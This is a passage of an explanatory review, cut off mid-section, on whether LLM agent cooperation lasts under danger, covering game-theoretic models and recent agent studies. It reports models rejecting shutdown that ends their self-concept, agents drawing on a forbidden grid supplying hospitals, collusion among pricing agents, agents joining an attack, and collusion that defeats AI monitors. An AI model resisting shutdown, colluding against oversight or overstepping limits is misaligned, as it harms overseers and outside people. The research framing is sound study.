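# Stability of cooperation among AI agents under prolonged danger

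## What it means for AI agents to keep cooperating under danger

Groups of AI agents can cooperate because each member gains by it, and researchers now test whether that cooperation lasts when the group, or one of its members, is in danger. *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini, Torrielli and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple case in which five agents each hold a reserve of energy and use some of it whenever they produce text. Each simulated day, an agent can attempt a job to earn more energy, sit idle, or give part of its reserve to another agent. An agent whose reserve reaches zero shuts down, and only a gift from another agent can restart it. The agents still running must therefore decide each day whether to keep their energy or give some to an agent that has shut down or is about to.

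An agent in this research is an AI model that repeatedly reads its situation, acts and sees the result, usually with some memory and a set of tools. The model is nearly always a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots. In a social dilemma, each member of a group gains by holding back, but all do worse if everyone holds back. The daily decision becomes a social dilemma when a revived neighbour would earn the group more than the giver gives up. Defecting means taking the action that favours oneself at the group's expense.

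The prisoner's dilemma is the smallest social dilemma. Two agents choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The table shows commonly used payoffs, with the row agent's points first.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

An agent that defects earns 5 points instead of 3 if the other agent cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other agent defects. Because defecting earns more either way, game theorists call it the dominant choice. Two agents that each reason correctly about their own points therefore get 1 each, when they could have had 3. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025) gives the traditional names for the four payoffs, which must fall in this order: temptation (5), reward (3), punishment (1) and the sucker's cost (0). *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse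 in LLM-based MASs* (2025) adds the condition that twice the reward exceeds temptation plus sucker's cost. When the game repeats, this condition means that two agents taking turns exploiting each other average fewer points a round (2.5) than they would by steadily cooperating (3).

Recent models play a single round much as the theory predicts. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four social dilemmas, including a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. All six defected throughout when nothing in the rules rewarded cooperation.

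Groups can also fail without anyone defecting. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, trained one driving model on the American convention for making way for emergency vehicles and another on the Indian one. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. Both models had the same goal, so this was a failure of coordination, and better communication might have prevented it. A social dilemma is harder to solve, because agents can understand each other perfectly and still have reason to defect.

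### Why an agent might cooperate

Self-interest is one reason for agents to cooperate. If the same agents are likely enough to meet again, a favour now can earn one later. Tewolde and colleagues found that models which defect in a single round can cooperate under rules that reward cooperation, such as repeated play or enforceable contracts, and that the models justified most of their decisions at least partly by their own payoff. Copies of one model may have another self-interested reason. If two copies are bound to choose alike, they can only reach the 3, 3 or 1, 1 cells of the table, so cooperating gives each the higher payoff. Hammond and colleagues trace this reasoning to a long dispute in decision theory, where not everyone accepts it.

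An agent may also cooperate because its instructions tell it to serve the group. Hansen and colleagues changed the goal in the prompt from maximising the agent's own energy to maximising the total energy of all agents. In their main experiment, agents never donated under the individual goal, but donations were common under the group goal.

Agents may also keep cooperating out of habit, since training can leave a model with a tendency to share or to pay its part more or less regardless of the stakes. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) call such a pattern a default in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*. They use the word only to describe behaviour and don't claim to know the reasoning behind it.

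Apparent concern for other agents may be one such habit. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) looked for it in five models across seven settings and found uneven results. In one setting, an agent has filled a shared computing queue with its own jobs when a second agent arrives and cannot run anything. Grok 4.3 was the most willing to give up places in the queue, though it almost never comforted another agent in distress. Claude Opus 4.8 comforted a subordinate agent more often than any other model but was among the less generous in the queue. How often an agent comforts others is therefore a poor predictor of what it will give up for them. Opus 4.8 also showed more concern when it had to give up less to help, so help observed in easy conditions may not carry over to hard ones.

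Cassel and colleagues call all this *apparent* concern. An agent that shares with a partner unable to repay it may be pursuing a larger goal, or may simply avoid anything that resembles harm.

In calm conditions, an agent that cooperates for future favours, one that follows an instruction and one with a fixed habit will each earn 3 points every round, so their records don't show why they cooperate. The difference is especially hard to see in self-play, a test in which every member of the group is a copy of the same model. Huynh and colleagues point out that copies that respond to the stakes can play exactly like copies that follow a fixed rule, because no partner behaves differently enough to expose the rule.

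Danger can make self-interested agents, agents that serve the group's total payoff, and habitual cooperators behave differently, and it doesn't always reduce cooperation. A self-interested agent should stop helping a partner that is about to shut down for good, because it has nothing more to gain from that partner. If the danger threatens the agent too, and its own contribution might avert it, the agent should help more than before. An agent that serves the group's total payoff should keep giving even if that ends its own run, but should let a member shut down when the rescue would lose the group more than it gains. A habitual cooperator carries on as usual, whether or not that does any good.

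Huynh and colleagues used this logic in a game where players pay into a pool to avert a disaster. When they set the chance of disaster to zero, paying in became a pure loss, but four of the five models still paid, which looks like habit. Most of those contributions shrank when the prompt stated that only the agent's own payoff mattered, so instructions can at least partly override the habit. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, found an even larger effect of wording: one sentence of framing could raise the rate at which agents accepted their own removal from a group from 2.5% to 91%. Whatever leads a model to cooperate may therefore depend on the prompt as well as the model, and a test under one prompt may reveal little about how the model behaves under another.

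### What kind of danger

Huynh and colleagues used a collective-risk dilemma, a game in which the group must jointly pay enough to avoid a possible disaster that would take everyone's savings. Every player faces the same threat, so private and common interests partly coincide. But unless the disaster is certain, a player that pays less than its neighbours can expect to finish ahead of them whether or not the group reaches its target.

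Agents can create the danger themselves by using up a shared resource. Rehm's agents fish a common lake, where the fish they leave double by the next round, up to the lake's capacity. A lake that holds 100 units can yield 50 a round indefinitely. The five agents need only 35 in total, so modest restraint is enough. In the harshest version, the capacity falls to 56 and the sustainable catch to 28, so the five can no longer all get enough through restraint alone.

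Finally, single agents can face elimination, meaning permanent or temporary removal from the simulation or task. In the simulation that Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) describe in *Survival at Any Cost?*, four agents try to last 13 turns. Each loses a unit of power per turn, and an agent that reaches zero is permanently removed. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) applies a similar rule to agents whose prompts don't include survival as a goal. Elimination creates the widest gap between what happens to a member and what happens to its group, because the others can carry on and may even benefit. Rehm's agents, for example, can write and pass laws that exile a member, which leaves more fish for the rest. Because his lake simulation combines a failing resource with the removal of individuals, its results should be interpreted with both dangers in mind.

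The timing of danger matters as well as its type. A group that faces a one-in-ten chance of destruction in every round survives ten rounds about 35% of the time, so a single shock with a 65% chance of destroying it would be just as deadly. But the two create quite different incentives. Agents that survive the single shock have a safe future, so a partner's goodwill becomes valuable again. Under recurring danger, each new favour carries the risk that nobody will survive to return it. Recurring danger also depletes reserves, but it gives agents time to learn how their partners behave under pressure, which could help or hurt cooperation.

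The severity of a disruption may be a weaker guide than one would expect to how well AI agents keep cooperating. *Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems* (2024), an early attempt to measure this, varied both the strength and the number of disruptions. Groups of agents that had learned by trial and error coped worse with two milder disruptions than with two stronger ones. According to the paper, variation between scenarios may have contributed, so the finding is mostly a reason not to assume that a group that withstands one big shock will withstand several small ones.

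### Stability and collapse

Cooperation is stable to the degree that it is likely to persist over a stated period of danger and to return after a shock. The period must be stated because a group that is almost sure to hold together for twelve rounds may have poor odds over a thousand. *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025) uses a related idea, the ability of agents to sustain collective welfare under disruption. Welfare and cooperation usually rise and fall together, but a windfall can keep a selfish group comfortable, and a loyal group can starve if the shared resource is too small. The choice of measure can also change the result. Rehm counts a community as intact if it completes all twelve rounds and nobody starves. Rehm records deliberate exile separately, so a group that voted out two members could still count as intact.

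Collapse occurs when the shared resource, or the group itself, can no longer recover. A lake with no fish has collapsed because none are left to reproduce. Some researchers also use "cooperation collapse" to describe a group's slide into mutual defection, but agents that defect in one round can cooperate in the next, as long as they and their resource survive.

### What survival means for software

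Self-preservation is behaviour that keeps an agent active. The term does not imply feelings or a wish to live. Hansen and colleagues likewise say they use "survival" only by analogy, for agents that stop operating when their budget runs out. *Human Values Matter* (2026) distinguishes self-preservation from power-seeking by what the agent already has. Attacking a neighbour to get the minimum needed to continue counts as self-preservation, but the same attack counts as power-seeking if the agent already has plenty.

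Usually only one run of the model ends in such a case. The model's weights, the numbers that training produced, remain intact, and other copies keep running elsewhere, sometimes as other players in the same game.

What counts as an ending for a model depends on what the model takes itself to be. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, tested this by training five models to identify with one of five things: their weights, the running process, the family of related models, their goal or their preferences. The training texts described only what "I" referred to and when it would cease to exist, with no mention of wanting to continue. Even so, the models became more likely to reject whatever would end the thing they identified with. Rejections rose by 52 percentage points for models that identified with the running process and 45 for those that identified with their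 weights, but only 8 for those that identified with a goal.

Hao and Ho asked the models to approve a shutdown that would delete the current deployment and hand its work to a replacement. Models that identified with their weights approved 74% of the time when the replacement was identical, but only 18% of the time when it was an unrelated system. An agent that accepts its own shutdown may therefore be giving up nothing that it treats as itself.

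An agent sacrifices itself when it gives up its own survival, its score or the rest of its run for the benefit of others. During the 2026 Hugging Face incident, in which agents joined in an attack, some agents gave up their own task scores to test techniques for their peers. Cassel and colleagues think these agents may have treated the whole swarm as their identity, in which case they were helping a larger self. The blog post *self sacrifice in an ai agent swarm is individually rational* proposed instead that a selfish agent could do well to commit in advance to a scheme of such sacrifices, since it would gain from others' sacrifices more often than it would have to make one. Its author later doubted that common training methods would produce agents that reason this way. Because the motive remains open, self-sacrifice has to be defined by what the agent loses and who benefits.

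### Stable cooperation for a bad end

Cooperation that survives every danger may still be unwanted. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) warned that agents which cooperate well can harm those outside the group and undermine useful competition. Hammond and colleagues call unwanted cooperation between AI systems collusion, and the clearest examples come from markets. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), pricing agents whose prompts were repeatedly revised to increase profit learned to coordinate their prices steadily, and they continued to do so in markets that were new to them. This cooperation is a success if judged only by its persistence, but it comes at customers' expense.

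Danger can make the problem worse. Mohammadi and Yavari's agents can also draw power from a forbidden grid that supplies hospitals and homes, so a group could keep all its members running by harming people outside it. Cooperation matters more directly to safety work because some methods use one AI model to monitor another and fail if the two collude. Cassel and colleagues note that an agent that regards shutdown as a harm may have a motive to protect other agents from it, although nobody has yet shown that concern for other agents leads current models to collude in this way.

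## Working out whether self-interested cooperation can last

A self-interested agent keeps cooperating only while it stands to lose more from a partner's later retaliation than it can gain by defecting now. Game theorists calculate this from the payoffs and the continuation probability, which is the chance that the same agents will meet for another round. Danger weakens the incentive to cooperate by lowering that chance, but it can also strengthen the incentive by making a living partner more useful. A tester who knows the rules of a simulation can often calculate which effect should be larger before running any agents.

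### The condition for repeated play

Suppose two agents play the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs already given: temptation T = 5, reward R = 3, punishment P = 1 and sucker's cost S = 0. Both follow a strategy that never forgives. Each cooperates until the other defects, and from then on defects in every round. If w is the continuation probability, an agent that always cooperates can expect a total of

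R + wR + w²R + ... = R / (1 − w).

An agent that defects now collects T once and P in every later round, for a total of

T + wP / (1 − w).

Cooperating pays at least as well when the first total is no smaller than the second, which simplifies to

w ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

For these payoffs, the minimum w is 2/4, or 0.5. If w is 0.6, an agent can expect 7.5 points from cooperating and 6.5 from defecting. If w is 0.4, it can expect 5 from cooperating and about 5.7 from defecting.

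Self-interested agents can't sustain cooperation unless the condition is met, but meeting it doesn't guarantee that they will cooperate. When it is met, cooperation between two agents is an equilibrium, meaning that neither gains by changing its strategy alone. But two agents that always defect are also in equilibrium, whatever the value of w, because an agent that cooperates with a permanent defector gets 0 instead of 1.

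Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, extended this reasoning beyond the prisoner's dilemma. He showed that self-interested players can sustain outcomes better for all of them than the equilibrium of a single round, if they threaten to return to that equilibrium after a defection. His argument assumes that the game has no fixed end, that players see each other's moves and that they care enough about the future. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) describe his work as an early exception in a literature that mostly studied endless games without discounting, in which distant payoffs count as much as immediate ones. A constant chance that the game will end has the same mathematical effect as discounting. Friedman (1973) published a correction because one of the paper's propositions was not true in general, but the two-agent condition above doesn't depend on that proposition.

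Robert Axelrod and William Hamilton applied repeated play to biology in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1981), using w for the chance that two organisms meet again. They studied tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. Because tit for tat forgives, a partner can exploit it by alternating between defection and cooperation. The partner gains from this unless w is at least (T − R) / (R − S), which is 2/3 for the payoffs here. Tit for tat therefore needs a higher w to sustain cooperation than permanent retaliation does.

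### Adding danger to the calculation

To separate danger from other reasons for a game to end, suppose the game has a 0.9 chance of continuing after each round if both agents survive, and ends if either doesn't. If each agent independently survives a round with chance s, the continuation probability is 0.9 × s × s. Steady cooperation is possible when s is 0.8, which gives 0.576, but not when s is 0.7, which gives 0.441. The threshold is about s = 0.745.

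The chance of survival is multiplied in twice here because the relationship needs both agents. If a single danger spares or removes both together, the chance is multiplied in only once. Survival chances of 0.8 and 0.7 then give 0.72 and 0.63, and cooperation can hold at either. Two simulations in which individual agents fail equally often can therefore lead to opposite predictions if agents fail together in one and separately in the other.

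The calculation assumes that an agent's actions don't affect who survives. What an agent would earn after losing its partner therefore doesn't affect the result, because it would earn the same amount whether or not it had cooperated.

The same arithmetic can compare a single shock with a recurring danger. Suppose two agents know that one shock will come after the present round, that both will survive it with probability p, and that each later round will follow with probability 0.9. An agent that cooperates can expect 3 + 27p points and one that defects 5 + 9p, so cooperating does at least as well if p is at least 1/9. If the danger returns after every round, the probability that both survive must be at least 5/9 each time for cooperating to do as well as defecting.

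Even when two agents can't sustain steady cooperation, they may be able to take turns exploiting each other. The agent whose turn it is to give earns 0 now and 5 in the next round, if there is one, which beats permanent defection once w exceeds 0.25. At w = 0.441, the agent that gives first can expect about 2.7 points, compared with 1.8 if both always defect. A tester who counts only the rounds in which both agents cooperate would miss this arrangement. The agents must also agree on who gives first, which is the worse position because a second round is unlikely.

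### A known last round

All of these results depend on the agents not knowing which round will be the last. If they know there will be exactly 20 rounds, both defect in round 20 because there is no future cooperation to protect. In round 19, each knows the other will defect in round 20 whatever happens now, so both defect again. The same reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, applies to every earlier round. Cooperation is therefore possible in a game that has a 0.9 chance of continuing after each round, and so lasts ten rounds on average, but not in one known to last exactly a thousand rounds, at least between agents that reason this way and expect each other to do so.

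Fixed-length simulations, such as Rehm's with twelve rounds or Mohammadi and Yavari's with thirteen turns, have a last round of this kind if the agents know the length. Agents may then defect near the end because the simulation is about to finish, which has little to do with danger. Danger that grows on a known schedule can have a similar effect. If agents can foresee a point after which no future is worth protecting, they have a reason to defect from that point on, which also removes their incentive to cooperate in the rounds before it.

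Milchtaich and Weiss (2002), in *Acquired Cooperation in Finite-Horizon Games*, describe players who find defection less attractive the more they have cooperated, which can sustain cooperation through a known last round. As an invented illustration, suppose that in a three-round game each agent gets 3 points for mutual cooperation and 5 for defecting against a cooperator, but one round of mutual cooperation lowers the 5 to 2.5. Cooperating with a cooperator then earns more than defecting, even in the last round. An agent that cooperates throughout gets 9 points. An agent that defects at the start gets 5, then 1 in each remaining round because its partner stops cooperating, for a total of 7. A language model's preferences may not change like this during a run, but the example shows that steady cooperation up to a known last round need not be a mistake.

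### When a living partner is worth protecting

Backward induction also relies on payoffs that add up from one round to the next. When the payoff is survival, the chances of surviving each round multiply instead, and an agent that harms its partner today may have to face tomorrow's danger alone. Eshel, Weinshall and Sansone (1994) asked how much risk a selfish player should accept to save an unrelated partner's life. In their model, the rules change at random from one encounter to the next, and the outcome of each encounter affects whether a player can take part in later ones. They found that evolution should favour moderate altruism even in some prisoner's dilemma encounters, because it keeps a potential partner alive.

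Biologists say that a helper has a stake in its partner when it benefits from the partner's survival. Animals that rest in the shade of a tree would benefit from protecting it, even though the tree doesn't notice or return the help. The threat of retaliation, by contrast, works only if the partner can see a defection and respond.

An invented example with two guards shows how a stake can stop backward induction. The guards face one attack in each of two rounds, and each can stand guard or flee. The table gives a guard's chance of surviving one round. Within a round, the guards live or die independently of each other.

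| | Partner guards | Partner flees | No partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard stays | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Guard flees | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Fleeing gives a guard a better chance of surviving a single round whatever its partner does, so each round on its own is a prisoner's dilemma. In the last round both guards flee, and a guard's probability of surviving it is 0.6 if its partner is alive when the round starts and 0.5 if it is alone.

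In the first round, an agent that stands guard beside a guarding partner survives with a chance of 0.9. Its partner is then still alive with a chance of 0.9 and dead with a chance of 0.1. The agent's chance of surviving both rounds is

0.9 × (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.531.

If it flees instead, its own chance in the first round rises to 0.95 but its partner's falls to 0.5:

0.95 × (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5225.

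Guarding is slightly better, even though both agents know they will flee in the last round. But mutual flight in the first round is also an equilibrium, because an agent whose partner flees has a 0.336 chance of surviving both rounds if it flees too, and only a 0.2975 chance if it stays. Each agent's chance of survival is almost 20 percentage points lower when both flee in the first round than when both guard.

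An agent should therefore guard in the first round only if it thinks its partner is at least 82% likely to do the same. The result is also sensitive to a lone survivor's chance in the second round. If that chance rose from 0.5 to just over 0.52, fleeing would become the better choice even with a loyal partner.

In this example, guarding becomes more attractive when the danger lasts longer. If its partner guards until the last round of a three-round game, an agent has about a 0.45 chance of surviving by doing the same, and about a 0.37 chance by fleeing in the first round and then returning to guarding. This difference is almost ten times as large as in the two-round game, because an agent left alone early has more rounds to survive by itself.

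*The consequences of switching strategies in a two-player iterated survival game* (Salagnac and Wakeley, 2021) analyzes the general version. Each player decides in advance when to switch from cooperating to defecting for the rest of the game. In the paper's prisoner's dilemmas, defecting in the last round always benefits the defector. But when lone survivors do badly, defecting usually helps a player only in the last few rounds, even in a very long game. The guard example shows why. Fleeing a loyal partner adds 0.05 to an agent's own chance of surviving the round but cuts the chance that both survive from 0.81 to 0.475.

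Salagnac and Wakeley also drew survival chances at random to see how common these checks on defection are. Across the full range of prisoner's dilemmas they considered, further defection benefited an agent whatever its partner's strategy in about 67% of cases. The figure fell to 23% in a milder set, where agents with a partner survived each round at least 90% of the time and lone agents at least 70%. Both percentages depend on how the survival chances were drawn, so they are a poor guide to how often any particular kind of simulation would support cooperation.

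If being alone is bad enough, an agent can improve its own chance of survival by protecting an unreliable partner. Suppose lone survival in the guards' example falls to 0.4 and the danger lasts three rounds. Beside a partner that always flees, an agent survives with a chance of 0.1522 if it guards in the first round and then flees, and 0.1507 if it always flees. The gain is tiny, but it doesn't depend on the partner ever guarding in return.

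*A two-player iterated survival game* (Wakeley and Nowak, 2019) models players that always cooperate or always defect. In one of its games, each player has a 0.8 chance of surviving a round if both cooperate and a 0.7 chance if both defect. When a defector is paired with a cooperator, the defector's chance is 0.9 and the cooperator's is 0.6. A lone player's chance is only 0.3. Defecting is the better strategy in games of one or two rounds. In games of three or four rounds, cooperating is better with a cooperating partner, and from five rounds on it is better with either type. Most players die within five rounds, however. A player who starts in a cooperating pair survives that long about 16% of the time, compared with 6% in a defecting pair. Where lone players survive well, prolonged danger can instead favour defection, and may remove an advantage that cooperation had in a single round.

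Both papers assume that the two partners survive or die independently within a round. Eshel and Shaked's *Partnership* (2001) dropped that assumption in a similar game. According to Wakeley and Nowak, it lets the probability that both partners survive a round take any value, so partners can protect each other more or less than their separate chances of survival would suggest. This matters for AI agents that share a server or a budget, since one failure may remove them all and leave no lone survivor.

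### Agents close to elimination

An agent that expects elimination soon has little to gain from future cooperation. If its chance of surviving the round is 0.2 and its partner is perfectly safe, the chance of another round together is 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.18. That chance is the same for both agents, so the safe agent should defect first if it expects the endangered one to defect. Axelrod and Hamilton similarly predicted that organisms would become less cooperative with their partners when illness or age made further meetings unlikely.

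Low reserves can encourage an agent to defect even when it could still recover. Suppose agents with the usual payoffs must spend 1 point every round to stay active. An agent with no reserve can guarantee its survival by defecting, which earns at least 1. If it cooperates and its partner defects, it earns nothing and drops out. An agent with ten points saved can risk cooperating because it would stay active even if its partner defected. Two agents running on the same model and facing the same partner may therefore behave differently just because one has been luckier.

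How much a self-interested agent gains by rescuing an endangered partner depends on how much the rescue improves the partner's chance of survival. Suppose the agent expects to gain 5 points from future rounds if its partner survives. A gift that raises the partner's chance of survival from 0.2 to 0.8 is worth 0.6 × 5, or 3 points, so the agent benefits if it gives up fewer than 3 points. A gift that only postpones the partner's elimination by a round is worth much less. Hansen and colleagues' agents face this decision when a neighbour runs out of energy. Their refusal to donate under the individual goal is consistent with self-interest if they expected little in return.

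It is harder to predict what a self-interested agent will do if it is certain to disappear regardless of its actions. It should take the largest immediate payoff if points still count, but otherwise it has nothing to gain from defecting and no reason to harm anyone. Continued cooperation is therefore better evidence of an instruction or a habit if the agent could still have gained by defecting.

### Group size, mistakes and replaced partners

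Larger groups usually need a higher continuation probability to sustain cooperation. Suppose each member can contribute 1 point to a pool, the pool grows by 60%, and all members then share it equally. If everyone stops contributing for good after a single defection, two members need a continuation probability of at least 0.25. Five need about 0.53 and ten about 0.58, because each member gets back a smaller share of what it contributes. Danger makes cooperation even harder for larger groups if the loss of any member ends the whole project. If each member has a 0.8 chance of surviving and the project has the same 0.9 chance of continuing otherwise, the continuation probability is 0.576 for a pair and only 0.295 for a group of five.

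A group that can carry on without a lost member avoids that problem, but each member then matters less to the others. *Social bond dynamics and the evolution of helping* (2024) notes that mutual dependence is strongest in small groups and weakens as they grow. In that paper's model, dependence alone produced very little helping, even in groups of two. Substantial helping evolved when individuals could also return favours. The two guards' stake in each other's survival may therefore be a weaker reason to cooperate where being alone is less dangerous or helping requires a greater sacrifice.

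Mistakes are especially damaging under a strategy that never forgives, because one accidental defection ends cooperation for good. If each of two agents defects by accident in 1% of rounds, the chance that they get through 50 rounds without a mistake is about 37%. Mistakes also weaken the incentive to cooperate, since cooperation may break down anyway. At a continuation probability of 0.576, cooperation remains worthwhile if each agent errs in 5% of rounds, but not if each errs in 10%. Tit for tat forgives, but two agents using it can fall into alternating retaliation after one mistake.

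Agents that can talk might agree to overlook a defection. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, explain why this can undermine cooperation. Punishing a defector often hurts the punisher too, so after a defection both players may prefer to start again, and a player who expects this has less to fear from defecting. They found that in many games the prospect of renegotiation strictly limits how much cooperation players can sustain. Better communication may therefore help a pair recover from an accidental defection but make deliberate defection more tempting.

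Replacing lost partners can preserve the incentive to cooperate or destroy it, depending on what the newcomer knows. If a newcomer takes over its predecessor's memory and continues any retaliation, an agent's relationship lasts as long as the agent does. At a survival chance of 0.7, the agent's continuation probability then rises from 0.441 to 0.63, and steady cooperation becomes possible. An agent that also regarded its own replacement as itself, as some of Hao and Ho's models seemed to, would use a continuation probability of 0.9. But if newcomers know nothing of the past and agents can change partners freely, a defector can collect 5 points from one partner and move on to the next. Rules that carry reputations from one partner to another address this problem.

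When agents can find new partners, they also have less to gain from keeping a particular partner alive. An agent looking for partners has good reason to appear generous, but less reason to help an existing partner when nobody is watching. *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation* (2025) reports both effects. Testers who let agents choose partners should therefore look at unobserved help as well as observed help.

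### Cooperation in harsh environments

Peter Kropotkin argued in 1902 that mutual aid was a major force in evolution, after seeing animals in northern Eurasia endure winters and migrations together. As Wakeley and Nowak point out, he seems not to have noticed that members of any such partnership are also tempted to gain at the others' expense. Later researchers built models to find out when hardship overcomes that temptation.

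Smaldino, Schank and McElreath (2013) simulated a population playing the prisoner's dilemma in which everyone faces a high cost of living. According to Wakeley and Nowak's account, cooperation can win when that cost would otherwise drive the population to extinction and individuals need occasional contact with cooperators to survive. But the cooperators succeeded only because they could form clusters. Zhang and Hui (2011), in *Eco-Evolutionary Feedback and the Invasion of Cooperation in Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, reached a compatible result. High mortality helped cooperators invade a population, though they still had to meet one another more often than they would by chance.

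Hardship can also mean that children take more resources to raise. In *Simulating the Evolution of the Human Family* (2013), populations facing this hardship had more cooperators in the long run. Andras, Lazarus and Roberts (2007) argued mathematically in *Environmental adversity and uncertainty favour cooperation* that resources are less predictable for individuals in harsher environments. Their simulations of selfish individuals produced more cooperation as this uncertainty increased.

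Most of these models explain which behaviour spreads as individuals die and reproduce. A language model doesn't evolve during a simulation, so the results don't predict what a particular agent will choose when conditions worsen. They become more relevant if an operator repeatedly removes agents that fail and copies those that survive. Even then, the models differ on whether cooperators must deal mainly with one another to spread. In Smaldino, Schank and McElreath's simulation, they must. In Wakeley and Nowak's game, cooperators can spread even when partners meet at random, if the danger lasts long enough. Two cooperators must also be more likely to both survive a round than any other pair, and more likely to do so than a lone player is to survive it.

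Harsh conditions can also discourage cooperation. *Adversity and cooperation in heterogeneous pairs* (2019) models both a common-enemy effect, in which hardship increases cooperation, and a deterrence effect, in which hardship reduces it. When the two players are similar, the common-enemy effect appears if cooperating means giving up a lot, and the deterrence effect appears if it means giving up little. When the players are very different, the pattern reverses. The model is highly simplified, but it gives a reason not to assume that a group of identical agents will respond to danger in the same way as a group whose members run on different AI models.

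## Testing whether agents respond to a shared catastrophe

To test whether agents respond to danger, a researcher can vary the chance of a disaster and check whether they contribute more to prevent it when it is more likely. Researchers often do this with the collective-risk dilemma. In its standard form, six players each start with 40 units and play ten rounds. In every round, each player privately puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool, then sees what the others contributed. If the pool holds at least 120 units at the end, all players keep whatever they didn't contribute. If it falls short, there is a probability p that everyone loses whatever they have left. Nobody gets contributions back in either case.

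Disaster can strike only once, after the last round. The game therefore tests whether a group can keep up a joint effort as a threat approaches, but not whether it could recover afterwards.

### When the target is worth reaching

The cheapest way to reach the target costs 120 units, or 20 per player, and leaves each player with 20 on average. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 40 with probability 1 − p, which is worth 40(1 − p) on average. The two are equal when

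40(1 − p) = 20, so p = 1/2.

Below this turning point, a group that wants the highest average payoff should contribute nothing. Above it, the group should contribute exactly 120.

Suppose p is 0.9. If all six players contribute a fair share of 20, or 2 per round, each keeps 20 for certain. If nobody contributes, each has a 10% chance of keeping 40, for an expected payoff of 4. Now suppose five players contribute 20 and the sixth contributes 18. The pool ends at 118, 2 short of the target, and the sixth player has a 10% chance of keeping 22, for an expected payoff of 2.2. Holding back 2 units has reduced its expected payoff by 17.8, but it can still expect slightly more than the other five, who each expect 2. A tester who ranked the players by expected payoff would therefore put the one that caused the failure first.

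Contributing nothing is an equilibrium at any risk below certainty, because a single player can add at most 40 units and so can't reach the target alone. Above the turning point, groups that contribute exactly 120 are also in equilibrium, as long as no member contributes more than 40p. At p = 0.9 that limit is 36, so contributions can be quite uneven. Below the turning point the limit is less than 20, so six contributions within it can't add up to 120.

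The incentive to contribute grows as the game goes on, because past contributions can't be recovered. If everyone has paid 2 units in each of the first nine rounds, the pool stands at 108. A player that pays 2 more in the last round keeps 20, provided the others pay too. A player that withholds them keeps 22 with probability 1 − p, which is worse on average whenever p is above 1/11, or about 9%. At a 10% risk, a group that has come this far should therefore finish, even though it would have done better never to start. In a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, by contrast, a self-interested agent always gains by defecting at the end.

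### How people and evolving populations respond

Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) tested people under these rules in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*. Their groups reached the target in half of the games at a 90% risk and in none at a 10% risk, so people did respond to the danger, though often not by enough. According to *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* (2012), most groups missed the target by a small margin, which leaves players worse off than if they had never contributed. The players also had a reason to contribute beyond their own savings, because a successful group's money paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change (*Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, 2018).

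Santos and Pacheco (2011), in *Risk of collective failure provides an escape from the tragedy*, asked which behaviour would spread if individuals tended to copy whoever earned more. In their simpler game, each player contributes either a fixed fraction of its savings or nothing, and the group is safe if enough members contribute. A contribution changes the outcome only if it brings the group up to that threshold, so it raises the player's expected earnings when the chance of doing so, multiplied by the risk, exceeds the fraction contributed.

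In a group of six that needs three contributors, a player's contribution decides the outcome only when exactly two of the other five contribute. If the others decide independently, the chance of this never exceeds about 35%, so contributing 10% of savings can pay for itself only if the risk is above roughly 29%. In the ten-round game, the fair share is half of each player's savings, and a group that relies on fair shares needs all six players to pay. A player's share then pays for itself only if the risk, multiplied by the chance that the other five all pay, exceeds one half. The risk must therefore be above 50% even if the others are certain to pay.

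Contributors died out in Santos and Pacheco's model when there was no risk of catastrophe. With enough risk, they spread once their share of the population passed a certain level, then settled into a stable mix with non-contributors. Higher risk increased their share of that mix. In a population of 50, random copying errors could push contributors past that level, so at high risk they prevailed most of the time. Small groups did better than large ones, even when the number of contributors required grew in proportion to group size.

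Spreading contributions over several rounds can also help. *The Evolution of Strategic Timing in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (Hilbe, Abou Chakra and colleagues, 2013) found that cooperation was hardest at intermediate risk, where players could not count on the danger alone to motivate enough contributions. The option to contribute over time mattered most at that level of risk, especially in larger groups.

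### Five models playing copies of themselves

Huynh and colleagues ran 3,950 games to find out whether language models also contribute more as the risk rises. They tested one model from each of five developers: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and xAI's Grok 4.20. They chose models of the kind a company might deploy in large numbers. The Qwen and Grok versions don't have a separate reasoning mode, so the results may not carry over to the strongest models.

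In each round, every player received a fresh prompt with the rules and a full record of past contributions, but no running total for the pool. The base prompt called the pool a climate account, stated that the group must reach the target and included two hints at an equal split. It didn't specify what the player should try to achieve.

The main self-play experiment covered 11 risk levels, with ten games per model at each. The table shows the average amount each player contributed over a whole game at three of these levels. It also shows results from a later experiment with a more neutral prompt, which added that only the player's own cash payoff mattered. To maximise its average payoff, a group would contribute 0 per player at the two lower risk levels and 20 at the highest.

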